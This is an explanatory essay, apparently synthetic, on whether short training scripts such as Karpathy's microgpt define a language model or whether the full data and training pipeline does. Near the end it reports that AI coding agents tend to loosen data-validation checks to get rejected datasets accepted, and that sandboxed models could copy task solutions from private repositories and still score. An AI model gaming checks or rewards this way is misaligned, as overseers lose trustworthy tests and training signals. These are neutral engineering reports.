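# How far frontier training pipelines are from a short program

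## What it would mean for a short program to define a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and estimates what text comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to calculate an output from an input. To produce them, a developer writes a training program, the source code that sets up the network and then repeatedly adjusts its weights as it reads a very large body of text. The final weights are the model that the developer releases.

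A popular account holds that the training program is only a few hundred to a few thousand lines long, so even the most expensive model is basically a small piece of software. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026), a commentary on a script by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, says that the core technology of the AI revolution fits in 200 lines of Python, but adds that this may be an oversimplification. Karpathy is less guarded in *microgpt*, where he writes at the top of the script, "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." The line count depends on what the code has to do. Willison, in *karpathy/minGPT*, put an earlier Karpathy project at a few hundred lines, and in *nanochat* (2025) he put a fuller one that includes a chat interface at around 8,000.

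Whether the claim is true affects whether anyone can inspect such a system. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial on protecting stored information, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, lists eight design principles, the first of which is economy of mechanism, or keeping the design as simple and small as possible. Levchenko (2017) reprinted the passage in *Principles*, for a university course in computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder reason that a protection system has to prevent every unauthorised act, so a single gap defeats it. Normal use will not reveal the gap, because it does not involve trying improper routes. Somebody therefore has to look for it by reading the software line by line and examining the hardware, which can succeed only if the design is small. Later restatements make true but more general points, and tend to leave out this link between a program's length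 and its safety. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* says that a simpler design is easier to test and validate, and Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009), in *Principles of Computer System Design*, say that people are more likely to get a design right when there is less to build.

A trained network does badly by that standard. It may have a tendency that appears only on rare inputs, much like an access path that no ordinary user tries, and a person can't read its weights like lines of code. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), still counts the inner workings of these models among the field's open questions. A short training program seems to avoid this problem, because if the program defines the model, an inspector could read it in an afternoon instead of examining the weights. Whether that follows depends on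 what "defines" means, and understanding the possible meanings requires knowing what a training run does.

### One step of training

Before training, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a number. The network takes a sequence of tokens and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The weights start out random, so the first estimates are more or less random too.

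The loss measures how bad they are. For each position in the text, the training program looks up the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next, takes the logarithm and changes the sign. Over a batch $B$ of text with $n$ predictions, the loss is the average:

$$L(\theta; B) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. If the network assigns the correct token a probability of one half, the loss at that position is 0.69. If the probability is one quarter, the loss is 1.39, and if the network assigns equal probability to each of 100,000 tokens, the loss is about 11.5.

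Next the program calculates the gradient, written $\nabla L$. This is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. An optimizer then uses the gradient to change the weights. In its plainest form, gradient descent, one update is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_k; B_k)$$

After $k$ steps, the program uses a fresh batch to compute which direction each weight should move to lower the loss, then moves all the weights a little in those directions at once. The learning rate $\eta$ scales the size of each move. For example, if a weight is 0.80, its entry in the gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new value is 0.78. The program then repeats this with the next batch.

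Developers mostly use a refinement such as Adam. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and another, $v$, of their squares, and it moves the weight by $\eta \, m / (\sqrt{v} + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (The full method also corrects both averages for having started at zero.) A weight moves steadily when its gradient keeps the same sign and hardly moves when the sign keeps changing. The loop that applies Adam in Karpathy's script is under ten lines long.

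A short program can express the update rule because the rule stays the same from step to step, but the batch $B_k$ changes. After $K$ steps, the weights depend on their random initial values, every batch and the order of the batches, the learning rate at each step, and how the machines rounded their arithmetic.

### The stages of a run

Developers of current models go through this loop in several stages. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) describe training as a sequence of phases, each with its own data and objective, and each starting from the previous phase's final weights.

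| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Random weights and a very large, varied body of text, much of it from the web | A base model that can continue almost any text |
| Mid-training | The base model and a smaller, more selected body of text, often with more code, mathematics and long documents | A base model that is stronger in those fields and can often handle longer inputs |
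| Fine-tuning | That model and a set of demonstrations, such as questions with good answers | A model that responds in the manner of the demonstrations |
| Reinforcement learning | The fine-tuned model, a set of tasks and some means of scoring attempts at them | A model that more often produces attempts with high scores |

The last two rows are together called post-training, and developers often repeat them. The boundaries between stages are less clear than they look in a table. Liu and colleagues note that mid-training has no standard definition. They define it as an intermediate phase that mixes specialised text with general text and is shorter than pre-training but longer than fine-tuning. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) finds that developers do up to three things in this phase: improve the data, lower the learning rate and lengthen the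 context, which is the amount of text the model can take into account at once.

The survey also reports how much data each stage uses. The developers of Qwen3, a Chinese family of models, first trained on 30 trillion tokens, then on 5 trillion of higher quality with more science, code, reasoning and synthetic data (text written or rewritten by another model), and then on hundreds of billions of tokens to lengthen the context. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, followed by two context extensions of 60 billion each. A stage can also take more than one run of the training loop. For the smaller OLMo 2 model, with 7 billion weights, the developers ran mid-training three times on 50 billion tokens in different random orders and averaged the resulting weights.

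Van Duijn and colleagues explain that, for models that generate text, fine-tuning uses the same loss function as pre-training but on another kind of data. The formula for the loss above therefore covers the first three rows of the table, though the learning rate and other settings differ. To test the effect of changing only the data, Liu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion weights, small by current standards, on 128 billion tokens of web text. In some runs they replaced a fifth of the web text with code from an early point onward and kept the other training details the same. After identical fine-tuning on Python code, the billion-weight model that had seen the code mixture had a loss of 1.888 on held-out examples, against 2.174 for the one that had seen only web text. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the two had nearly equal losses of 3.315 and 3.316.

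Reinforcement learning does change the objective. There is no given text to predict. The model produces a complete attempt at a task, known as a rollout, and something scores it: a verifier, which is a program such as a set of unit tests, or a reward model, which is a trained network that stands in for a human judge. In the simplest version, for a task $x$, an attempt $y$ and a score $R$, the update is

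$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, R \, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This makes an attempt more probable in proportion to its score, and less probable if the score is negative. The rule is again one line long, but the score comes from outside the rule.

### Three senses of "defines"

The claim that a short program defines a language model could mean three things. The first is that a competent reader could learn from the code how such models are made. The second is that the code determines the weights, so anyone who ran it would get the same model. The third is that an inspector who has read the code has read everything a review requires. An inspector needs the third to be true, but most of the evidence people offer for the claim concerns the first.

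The three are easy to confuse because an ordinary sorting routine satisfies them all. Insertion sort takes each item of a list in turn and moves it left until the item before it is no larger. Ten lines of code can express this method, and they determine everything the routine does because it has no weights for anything else to set. A reviewer who reads them, and trusts the compiler and the machine, can be sure of the result for any list.

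A company might train a spam filter on its own mail. The code counts how often each word occurs in messages that employees have marked as spam and how often it occurs in the rest. It then scores a new message by adding up the logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies for each word. This takes perhaps thirty lines, which specify the method completely, as the sorting routine does. But the filter also depends on the mail, so a pharmacy and a law firm can run the same code and get filters that score the word "prescription" differently. Suppose a clerk at the pharmacy had a grudge against one supplier and marked all of its messages as spam. The filter will now throw away that supplier's invoices, and a reviewer couldn't discover this by reading the code. They would have to examine the mail and its labels, or the table of word counts computed from them.

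If the company builds its filter on a language model, the reviewer has more to examine, because the filter depends on text the company never saw as well as on the company's own mail. Van Duijn and colleagues give spam detection as an example of fine-tuning, in which a developer takes a network already trained on billions of words, adds a small layer for sorting messages into classes, and trains the whole on what may be only a few thousand examples.

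A program can also fix the weights without bounding the review, or the reverse. The company could store the mail archive, the labels and the code together. Anyone who ran this package would get the same filter, because the counting involves no chance, but the reviewer would have more to read than before. The company could instead wrap the filter in a few lines of code that only ever move a message to a folder and never delete it. A reviewer worried only about deletion would then need to read only the wrapper, whatever the word counts turn out to be. The third sense is therefore incomplete until someone says what the review is meant to establish, since reading a program may be enough for one purpose and nearly useless for another.

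Requiring a program to fix a language model's weights is a demanding test. Even Karpathy's script, which sets its own random seed so that its random choices are the same on every run, downloads its training text from another address instead of containing it.

### The positions and where they part

On one view, the training program is short, and most of the other code a developer maintains is there to run it faster and on more machines. The data is the program's input and isn't part of its definition, just as a particular list isn't part of the definition of a sorting routine.

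Others hold that the program is the whole pipeline: all the code, data, other models, people, hardware and decisions that went into producing the released weights. They argue that without some of these, the rest would produce a different model.

Others think lines of code are the wrong unit, whether the count is low or high. In their view, an inspector should instead count the data and the decisions people made in building a model, because these distinguish one model from another.

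Some of the disagreement is about the word "defines". The rest is about how developers actually train models:

- whether spreading a run over thousands of chips only speeds it up or also alters what the model learns;
- whether choosing, filtering and synthesising the training text is preparation of an input or part of the program;
- whether the many stages of post-training repeat one short method or each add something of their own;
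- whether a short program can be said to contain the judgement of a reward model, an automated grader or a paid human rater;
- whether the changes that engineers make while a run is under way affect the weights enough to count;
- how much of the pipeline a developer could remove and still get a model about as good.

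## The case that the training program is short

People who hold that the training program is short can point to Karpathy's microgpt, a complete example. It trains a small network of the same kind as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and then generates text with it. The script uses only Python's standard library, so it contains the whole calculation. It had 243 lines when Karpathy announced it on 11 February 2026, and gu-log's *Karpathy's Ultimate Reduction* (2026) quotes him as saying that he could not simplify it any further. He had cut it to 200 lines by the next day, when he published a guide to it on *Andrej Karpathy blog*.

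### What the 200 lines contain

About 150 of the lines are code, and the rest are comments and blank lines. The first few lines of code download a list of 32,033 first names and put it in random order. Another four lines make the tokenizer, which gives each letter a number and adds a 27th token to mark where a name begins and ends. The network then makes five predictions for "Emma", one for each of its four letters and one for the end of the name.

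Nearly 40 lines go to automatic differentiation, the procedure that works out the gradient. The script wraps every number in an object that records which numbers it came from and how quickly it changes with each of them. Take $L = ab + a$, with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$. The product $ab$ rises three times as fast as $a$, and $a$ also enters the sum directly, so $L$ rises $3 + 1 = 4$ times as fast as $a$. The script gets this result by starting at $L$ and working backwards. For each number $c$, it adds up the contributions of all the numbers $v$ that it calculated directly from $c$:

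$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = \sum_{v} \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} \, \frac{\partial v}{\partial c}$$

The same rule applies to two numbers or to billions. Karpathy notes that PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, runs the same algorithm on whole arrays of numbers at once.

The network takes 60 lines, 16 to create its weights and 44 to use them. For each token, it looks up 16 numbers that represent the letter and 16 that represent its position, and adds the two lists together. The next step, attention, is the only one in which information passes from one position to another. The network multiplies the numbers at each position by three tables of weights to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query at position $t$ with every key up to that point, then averages the values so that better matches count for more:

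$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s} \, v_s, \qquad a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query, which is 4 because the script splits the 16 numbers into four groups and does this for each group. The script then multiplies the result by two larger tables of weights, setting negative numbers to zero in between, and converts the outcome into 27 probabilities, one for each token.

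The training loop, including Adam, is 27 lines long. It trains on one name per step for 1,000 steps, which takes about a minute on Karpathy's laptop and uses about 3% of the list. The loss falls from about 3.3, the score for guessing at random among 27 tokens, to about 2.37. The last 14 lines generate new names by drawing a token according to the network's probabilities, feeding it back in, and repeating until the end marker is drawn. The results include "kamon" and "vialan".

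Making the network bigger doesn't make the script longer, because the number of layers and the width (the number of values that represent each token) are settings. Each layer has $12w^2$ weights, where $w$ is the width. Karpathy's script uses one layer and a width of 16, so that layer has 3,072 of the network's 4,192 weights. He describes current large models as having more than 100 layers and widths above 10,000. Changing the two settings to 100 and 10,000 would give the network about 120 billion weights.

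### Longer programs that do more

Microgpt is far too slow to train a useful model, but Karpathy has also written short programs that can. In nanoGPT, Karpathy (2022) put the network in one file and the training loop in another, each about 300 lines long (330 and 336 lines according to *REPO · NANOGPT*, a set of notes on the project). Karpathy reports that this code reproduces the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million weights, in about four days on one machine with eight GPUs (chips that do many calculations in parallel). The user can also train a toy model on Shakespeare's works in three minutes by changing only the settings file.

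| Project | Lines | Relies on | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 200 | Python alone | Training and sampling |
| minGPT | About 300 | PyTorch | Network and training loop |
| nanoGPT | About 670 | PyTorch | Training and fine-tuning, on one GPU or several machines |
| llm.c | Just over 1,000 | CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs | Training GPT-2, in the language C |
| nanochat | 8,304 | PyTorch | Every stage from the tokenizer to reinforcement learning, plus evaluation and a chat website |

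The line count for llm.c comes from Willison (2024). RepoPilot reports that Karpathy marked nanoGPT as deprecated in November 2025 and now directs users to nanochat. Nanochat matters most to the argument about length because it includes the post-training stages that the smaller projects leave out. Its first release had 8,304 lines in 44 files, according to Karpathy's README. In a later version, the user sets only the number of layers and the code calculates the remaining settings.

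These counts leave out the libraries the programs rely on. PyTorch calculates nanoGPT's gradients and supplies the code that runs on the GPU, so a reader of those 670 lines has to take a great deal on trust. Nanochat's list of required outside packages and their exact versions is 2,004 lines long. Microgpt addresses this objection because Karpathy wrote out the automatic differentiation that PyTorch normally provides. The claim is that libraries would only make it faster.

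### Carmack's estimate

John Carmack, a programmer known for the games *Doom* and *Quake*, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2022 that the code for artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably run to tens of thousands of lines, not millions, so one person could write it. By AGI he meant software that could learn to do any job a person does through a computer. He guessed that fewer than six important ideas were missing and that each would fit on the back of an envelope.

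He repeated the estimate the following year in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* and compared it with the Chrome browser, which he put at 20 to 30 million lines. He also said that the code for existing systems such as GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, runs to thousands of lines, though he acknowledged that this code depends on a big framework of supporting software.

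Carmack's main argument is biological. A person's DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, and he attributes about 40 megabytes of that to the brain. Since this is enough to produce human intelligence, he reasons, the instructions for intelligence can't be very long. But 40 megabytes of source code, at 40 characters a line, is a million lines. Carmack adds that DNA isn't tightly coded, so the useful part may be much smaller, but the 40-megabyte figure alone doesn't support an estimate of tens of thousands of lines.

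The comparison with DNA also counts against the stronger readings of "defines". Identical twins have the same DNA but different memories, and often different languages if they grow up apart. Their genes specify how a brain develops and learns, but not what it will know. Carmack allows for this, since he expects his short program to need many GPUs and a great deal of data, and then an education. His forecast was also about a program that nobody had written. According to Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), he was still working on the underlying problems three years later, with a robot that plays Atari games through a camera and a joystick. His remark about GPT-3 is better evidence because it concerns a system that exists.

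### What "just efficiency" covers

Karpathy's guide to microgpt lists many differences between the script and a production model such as ChatGPT. He says none of them changes the core algorithm, though he also calls them "what makes it actually work at scale."

The case is strongest for the differences in hardware. Microgpt multiplies two numbers at a time, while a GPU multiplies large tables of them, often using custom kernels, which are small programs that combine several operations to save time. Karpathy describes the mathematics as identical. He made a similar point about an earlier project, *minGPT*, writing that apart from the network itself the complexity was "just being clever with batching". This is correct in exact arithmetic, because adding up a thousand products gives the same total whether one chip does it or a thousand chips share the work. But real chips round their results,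 and Karpathy mentions that the low-precision arithmetic of large runs causes its own numerical problems.

Other items on his list change what the program calculates. Production models split text into pieces of words instead of letters. Their networks use newer ways of representing position, and many send each token through only some of their weights. Their training runs average the gradient over millions of tokens per step, while microgpt uses a single name. These changes may save computing time, but they also change the weights that training produces. "Efficiency" therefore has to include getting a better model for the same money as well as getting the same model sooner.

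A defender can reply that such changes can be written down briefly. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six models from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, the largest with 375 billion weights. The team kept the Transformer, the 2017 network design on which GPT-2 is also based, and added three components of its own. One modifies a step that takes four lines in microgpt, rescaling the numbers in groups instead of all together. For three of the models, the team took the number of layers and the width from Qwen3. Someone who understood microgpt would have to learn more to follow the K2 design, but they wouldn't have to start again.

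Karpathy's list also includes choosing settings, such as the learning rate and how it changes over a run. He writes that the right values depend on the model's size and the data, and that a mistake at scale can waste millions of dollars. The settings take up only a few lines of the program, but developers run many smaller experiments to find them.

The training text also differs, but defenders count it as input to the program. Karpathy points out that a user could replace the names with a file of city names or short poems and leave the rest of the code alone.

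The stages of post-training arguably run the same loop again. In the notes to nanoGPT, Karpathy treats fine-tuning as ordinary training. In his guide to microgpt, he argues that reinforcement learning still trains the model on documents, except that the model writes them and something else scores them. The K2 Team's software partly supports him. The team used one framework, xLLM, for pre-training, mid-training and fine-tuning. It built a separate one, RL360, for reinforcement learning, where the model has to act in a setting such as a search engine or a simulated conversation before there is anything to score. The update may follow the same short rule, but producing its input takes different code from reading a text file.

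### How long the short program would take

If the rest is efficiency, then microgpt's method should in principle be able to train a large model, and it is possible to estimate how long that would take. A standard approximation for the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in use for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the network makes a prediction, and calculating the gradient takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six. Karpathy uses the same formula in nanoGPT, with an extra term for attention.

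The largest K2-Horizon model uses 23.6 billion weights for each token, leaving aside the tables that convert tokens to and from numbers, and the K2 Team pre-trained it on 15.1 trillion tokens:

$$C \approx 6 \times (23.6 \times 10^9) \times (15.1 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.1 \times 10^{24}$$

If plain Python manages 10 million of these operations per second, the run would take $2.1 \times 10^{17}$ seconds, or about 7 billion years. This estimate leaves out attention and all the later stages.

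The assumed speed is, if anything, generous. A six-letter name requires seven predictions, so microgpt's 1,000 steps come to roughly $6 \times 4{,}192 \times 7 \times 1{,}000$, or 180 million operations. Karpathy's laptop did them in about a minute, which is 3 million per second. At that rate the K2 run would take about 23 billion years. (Elsewhere in his guide Karpathy says that a single step takes seconds, which would be much slower still, but this doesn't fit his own timing.)

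Karpathy's nanoGPT code gives the peak speed of an A100, an older Nvidia GPU, as 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 would need a little over 200 years to do the same computation, and 10,000 would need eight days if they lost no time to communication or anything else. Most of the speedup comes from the chip, which is about 30 million times faster than the assumed speed of Python.

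The script would also fail at this size for other reasons. Its backward pass calls itself once for every link in a chain of additions, and a network as wide as the largest K2 model can have chains of 6,144 links. By default, Python stops a program after about 1,000 nested calls. A programmer could fix that in a few lines, but memory is a harder problem. The script keeps an object for every intermediate result, so one K2 training sequence of 8,192 tokens would require nearly 400 trillion objects.

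People who think the program is short can accept all this, because the figures concern time and memory and their claim concerns the method. Sorting has the same gap between slow and fast programs. At a billion comparisons per second, insertion sort would take about eight years to put a billion names in order, while merge sort, which sorts small groups and combines them, would take about half a minute. Both return the same list, so insertion sort still specifies what a sorted list is, despite being slow.

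A programmer can prove that insertion sort works on a list of any length without running it on a long one, but no such proof shows that the loop in microgpt will turn 15 trillion tokens into a capable model. The 200 lines express the method. Developers know that it works at that size because they ran much longer and faster programs, with code that Karpathy left out, and looked at the results.

### From the method to the weights

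Karpathy's claim is narrower than the popular version. He says that somebody who understands microgpt understands "the algorithmic essence", and the script supports this by showing how a network turns text into predictions and learns from its errors. Adding the post-training stages takes only thousands of lines, as nanochat shows. A short program is therefore enough in the first of the three senses of "defines", because the code specifies the method.

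The weights depend on the training text as well as the code, and Karpathy's nanoGPT is a direct example. OpenAI never released WebText, the text on which it trained GPT-2, so Karpathy used OpenWebText, an imitation made by other people. On OpenWebText, OpenAI's own weights for the smallest GPT-2 have a loss of about 3.11, while the model that Karpathy trained reaches about 2.85. OpenAI's weights reach that loss only after further training on OpenWebText. The two networks have the same design and size, and Karpathy attributes the difference to the text.

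A short training program would not necessarily be quick to review. As with the spam filter, an inspector could not learn from reading the code what the trained network tends to produce. To argue that the review would also be short, defenders of the short-program view would need to show that a reviewer can safely ignore the training text, the scores used in reinforcement learning, and the effects of running the method on thousands of chips.

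## The case that the whole pipeline is the program

Engineers objected to the short-program picture of machine learning before large language models existed. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google drew a working system as a small box of learning code surrounded by larger boxes for work such as collecting and checking data, managing machines, monitoring, and delivering predictions to users. They suggested that a mature system might be at most 5% learning code, with the rest being "glue code" that moves data in and out of general-purpose packages.

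The 5% was an illustration, not a measurement, and it concerned systems such as those that predict clicks on advertisements. Some of the boxes, including the one for delivering predictions, have no effect on the weights. The paper's CACE principle, "changing anything changes everything", carries over better to language models. A trained system mixes its inputs together, so a change to one input can shift the weights on all the others. If the same is true of language models, nobody can dismiss the code around the training loop as incidental without checking how it affects the result.

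### The parts of one release

The K2 Team published far more of its pipeline than most developers do. For six models, *K2-Horizon* lists 380 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), logs of 58 training runs and 21.6 terabytes of training data. It also reports 17 code repositories, although its table lists 18.

| Stage | Repositories | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | pretraining-data-toolkit, search360 | Prepare and inspect text; search 994 million web documents for material on a question |
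| Data for later stages | PRism-curator, PRism-annotator, PRism-synthesis | Collect, label and turn into exercises the changes that programmers have proposed to shared projects on GitHub |
| | file-manipulation-pipeline, task-factory, LCQA | Make exercises from office files, scientific questions and long documents |
| | advisor, process_entry | Give hints to a model that is producing examples; reject malformed examples |
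| Pre-training, mid-training, fine-tuning | xLLM, xattn, xbridges | Train the network, convert checkpoints and connect to the software that runs the finished model |
| Reinforcement learning | RL360, ISO-RAM | Run and score attempts at tasks; merge separately trained models into one |
| Evaluation and use | Eval360, uno, llama.cpp | Run benchmarks; speed up text generation; run compressed copies of the models |

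Ten of the 18 repositories make, label or check training data. Only three belong to the framework that does the work of Karpathy's nanoGPT.

Even this release would not let an outsider produce the same weights. The 21.6 terabytes leave out the public datasets and multilingual text that the team used but did not redistribute, as well as the mid-training and post-training data, which an outsider would have to regenerate with the released code. That code uses other developers' models to generate text, which would not come out exactly the same twice. It also depends on websites as they were when the team visited them. The K2 Team made about 5 million requests to a web search service while building tasks and collected 45,000 examples of a model using live websites. So the pipeline includes more than the most complete package anyone is likely to download.

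### The same parts elsewhere

A second developer, Reflection, needed the same kinds of parts for its first open-weight model, Beam, which has 501 billion weights and uses 23.4 billion of them for each token. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) covers the network's design, the training recipe and the method for scaling them up on pages 6 to 8. It has about 14 pages on pre-training data, six on mid-training and nearly 50 on post-training.

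A separate chapter of about 14 pages covers infrastructure, with sections on loading data, placing work on GPUs, keeping spare machines, numerical precision and recovering from failures. Other sections cover judges, which are models that score attempts in reinforcement learning, and sandboxes, which are isolated environments where a model can run commands without affecting other machines. Page counts depend on how much explanation was included, so they are a poor measure of how much code Reflection has. But the chapter headings closely match the K2 inventory, so the K2 Team's pipeline is less likely to be just one group's untidy way of working.

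The pattern also holds for a much smaller model. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) describe a 16-billion-weight model from the chip maker AMD in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*. They trained it on 7.1 trillion tokens using AMD GPUs, then took it through mid-training, an extension to longer texts, fine-tuning on demonstrations, fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. For every stage before reinforcement learning they used a framework called Primus, which runs on Megatron-LM, Nvidia's library for spreading training over many GPUs. For reinforcement learning they used another framework, Miles, which the K2 Team also uses for that stage.

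This overlap weakens the pipeline view in one respect. If developers share Megatron-LM and Miles, those libraries are more like a compiler, which many programs rely on but nobody counts as part of each one. A reviewer could examine a shared library once for several models, provided each developer used the same version without altering it.

### How to count the code

Karpathy's projects range from 200 lines to about 8,300. The K2 Team counts repositories instead, which doesn't measure length well because a repository can hold a hundred lines or a million. Any comparable figure would depend heavily on the counting rule.

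The figure for nanochat leaves out PyTorch. RL360 might look small if counted the same way, because it relies on other people's software for much of its work. Miles collects the model's attempts, Harbor runs each one in its task environment, SGLang generates the text and Megatron-LM updates the weights. Including all of these would give a far larger total, but that total would be too large, because general-purpose libraries include code for chips, network designs and file formats that a particular run never uses.

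The K2 Team's own framework, xLLM, also contains code that ships with a run but goes unused. For example, xLLM can divide one long text among several GPUs, a technique called context parallelism. The team left this off throughout pre-training, when sequences were 8,192 tokens long, and for its largest model turned it on only when sequences reached about half a million tokens. Similarly, only one of the six models uses the code for the team's new version of attention.

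A coverage tool records which lines of a program run, so it would exclude idle code from the count. It would still include lines that cannot affect the weights, such as those that copy checkpoints to Amazon's storage service, and it would miss lines that ran months earlier on other machines to filter the text. A count that fits the pipeline view would therefore include every line, at any stage, whose output reached the weights. This is much harder to measure than the length of a repository. Carmack could put the code for GPT-3 at thousands of lines while acknowledging the big framework beneath it because he was counting what its developers had written for the model. A pipeline count would add the code they had relied on.

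### What other developers withhold

These inventories come from developers who chose to publish them. Closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could have tidier pipelines than the K2 Team, or much larger ones. Outsiders have little evidence either way, and even developers who release their models' weights often say little about how they made them.

In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) used the documents behind 41 releases from 17 model families to score each release on 24 yes-or-no criteria about pre-training. The criteria come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a regular assessment of how much developers disclose. The 14 releases that came with training code and data resources met an average of 16.1 criteria. The 27 that offered mainly weights met an average of 5.2, and none met more than 10. Part of the gap arises because access to code and data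 counted towards both the grouping and the score.

Developers described the stages of training in all 41 releases and stated the objective in 37. Of the 27 releases that offered mainly weights, 23 gave the size of the training text, but only five adequately explained how the developer had acquired it. None of the 27 provided access to the training code, enough information to reconstruct the data, or an adequate breakdown of the text by subject. Developers are most open about the stages and the objective, which a short program can express, so someone who learned about language models mainly from such reports could easily conclude that there was little else to know.

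Disclosure also does not improve steadily. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of neighbouring releases and found that the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Meta's report on the first Llama model named its sources of text and gave the proportion drawn from each, but Meta's later reports had no equivalent list. Islam and Zaman both checked every score against the documents, but they started from drafts by ChatGPT, so their scores were not independent of each other. A zero means that a document fell short of the requirement, and the developer may still have followed the practice.

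The sample contains no closed models, though the index does cover closed companies. Islam and Zaman summarise the index's 2025 edition as showing renewed declines, with lasting gaps on data and computing. But withholding information is weak evidence that the hidden parts matter, because a company might withhold its data sources either because they give it an advantage or because it fears a copyright suit.

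OpenAI gave a more direct account in April 2025, in a recorded conversation between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three staff members about pre-training GPT-4.5. They described a project that took about two years and involved hundreds of people, with smaller trial runs to find problems in advance. They still found faults after the main run had started. Several that looked unrelated were caused by a rare error in PyTorch's sum function, which someone reading the training loop would have had no reason to suspect.

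The staff also thought that five to ten people could now retrain a GPT-4-level model. That team would start with the software and experience the larger one had built up, so its size is weak evidence of the size of the pipeline, though people who hold the short-program view can take it as a sign that the method is simple once somebody has worked it out. They would also call the PyTorch error a fault in the equipment, because it made the machine depart from the intended calculation. The account shows that a closed laboratory also depends on a lot of code outside the loop, but not how much that code changed the model.

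### Parts that change the model

Karpathy agrees that production systems contain much more than his script, but says the rest is efficiency. Size alone therefore wouldn't persuade someone who thinks the program is short. To argue that the whole pipeline is the program, we need cases where something outside the training loop changed what the model did. The K2 Team reports several, mostly while describing its own mistakes.

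To teach its models to program, the K2 Team recorded 2.3 million sessions of another model working through coding tasks. The team had varied the tasks carefully but had not thought to vary the folder that held the code, which was always "/workspace". After training on these sessions, the team's model kept looking for /workspace in tests where the code was somewhere else. When a task did not state the location, the model needed twice as many commands, and its pass rate fell by 40%. The team then changed the folder names in the recordings and added a step in which the model checks where it is.

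The team also did little at first to check the format of the 13.8 million mid-training examples of models using tools, such as a search function or a calculator. Some examples used tools they had never declared, or called tools by the wrong names. Models from those early runs often called tools that did not exist, which the team blames on the faulty examples. It now passes every example of a conversation through process_entry, which rejects any whose tool calls do not match the declared tools. The team uses AI coding agents to process data, and the easiest way for an agent to get a rejected dataset accepted is to loosen the checks. The file containing these checks therefore begins with a warning that agents may not change the rules unless a person types a secret word.

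A defender of the short program would reply that both problems were in the training text, and that the loop trained the model on that text exactly as it should. That reply is consistent with the first sense of "defines", because the code still specifies the method. But an inspector could read every line of the loop and have no reason to expect trouble with folder names. Reading all 18 repositories might not have helped much either, because the fault was that a setting never varied, and the K2 Team found it by testing the model.

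Reinforcement learning provides cases that have nothing to do with the wording of a text. The K2 Team has the model make a group of $G$ attempts at the same task. Instead of using the raw score $r_i$ of each attempt in the update, it uses the score relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model makes four attempts and would succeed in all of them. Every score is 1, so the standard deviation is zero, and the software discards the group because there is nothing to compare. Now suppose the sandbox for the fourth attempt crashes and the software records a 0. The mean becomes 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the successful attempts get a value of 0.58 each and the crashed one gets −1.73. The update would make the fourth attempt less probable, even though the model did nothing wrong.

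To avoid this, the K2 Team's software works out why each attempt ended and discards the whole group if any attempt in it failed because of the equipment. Removing only the crashed attempt would introduce a bias, since long attempts and those with many tool calls fail more often. In some of its runs, the team also discards any attempt that contains text generated by weights more than five updates old. If text generation slowed while updates kept the same pace, the team would probably lose more of its long attempts, and the model would learn from a different selection. The formula would be the same, but code that looks like routine infrastructure determines which numbers go into it.

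Access settings can matter in the same way. The K2 Team gave its sandboxes a GitHub access token so that the sandboxes could make more requests to the site. By mistake, the token also gave access to the team's private repositories, where the models could find solutions to the tasks. An attempt that copied a solution could earn the same score as one that solved the problem. This is one way an access setting could change a model, but the K2 Team does not report how much it affected the final weights.

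Some code affects what a model does without changing its weights. Before a model can use a tool, other software has to describe the tool to it in text. An early version of the K2 Team's software left out some of the details, so a model booking a flight might supply a field called "date_of_birth" when the tool expected "dob". In one evaluation, correcting the descriptions raised accuracy on a tool-calling benchmark from 74.65% to 76.98%. To know how often the model would make a faulty booking, an inspector would have to read this code as well as the training loop.

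### Parts that leave it much the same

Other parts of the pipeline fit Karpathy's description well. The uno repository speeds up text generation by up to 2.2 times, and the K2 Team describes the method as lossless, meaning the output is no worse. The team's first version of the software that coordinates reinforcement learning attempts could handle only about 1,000 at once, so the team spent much effort on it, and the added capacity mostly shortened the wait.

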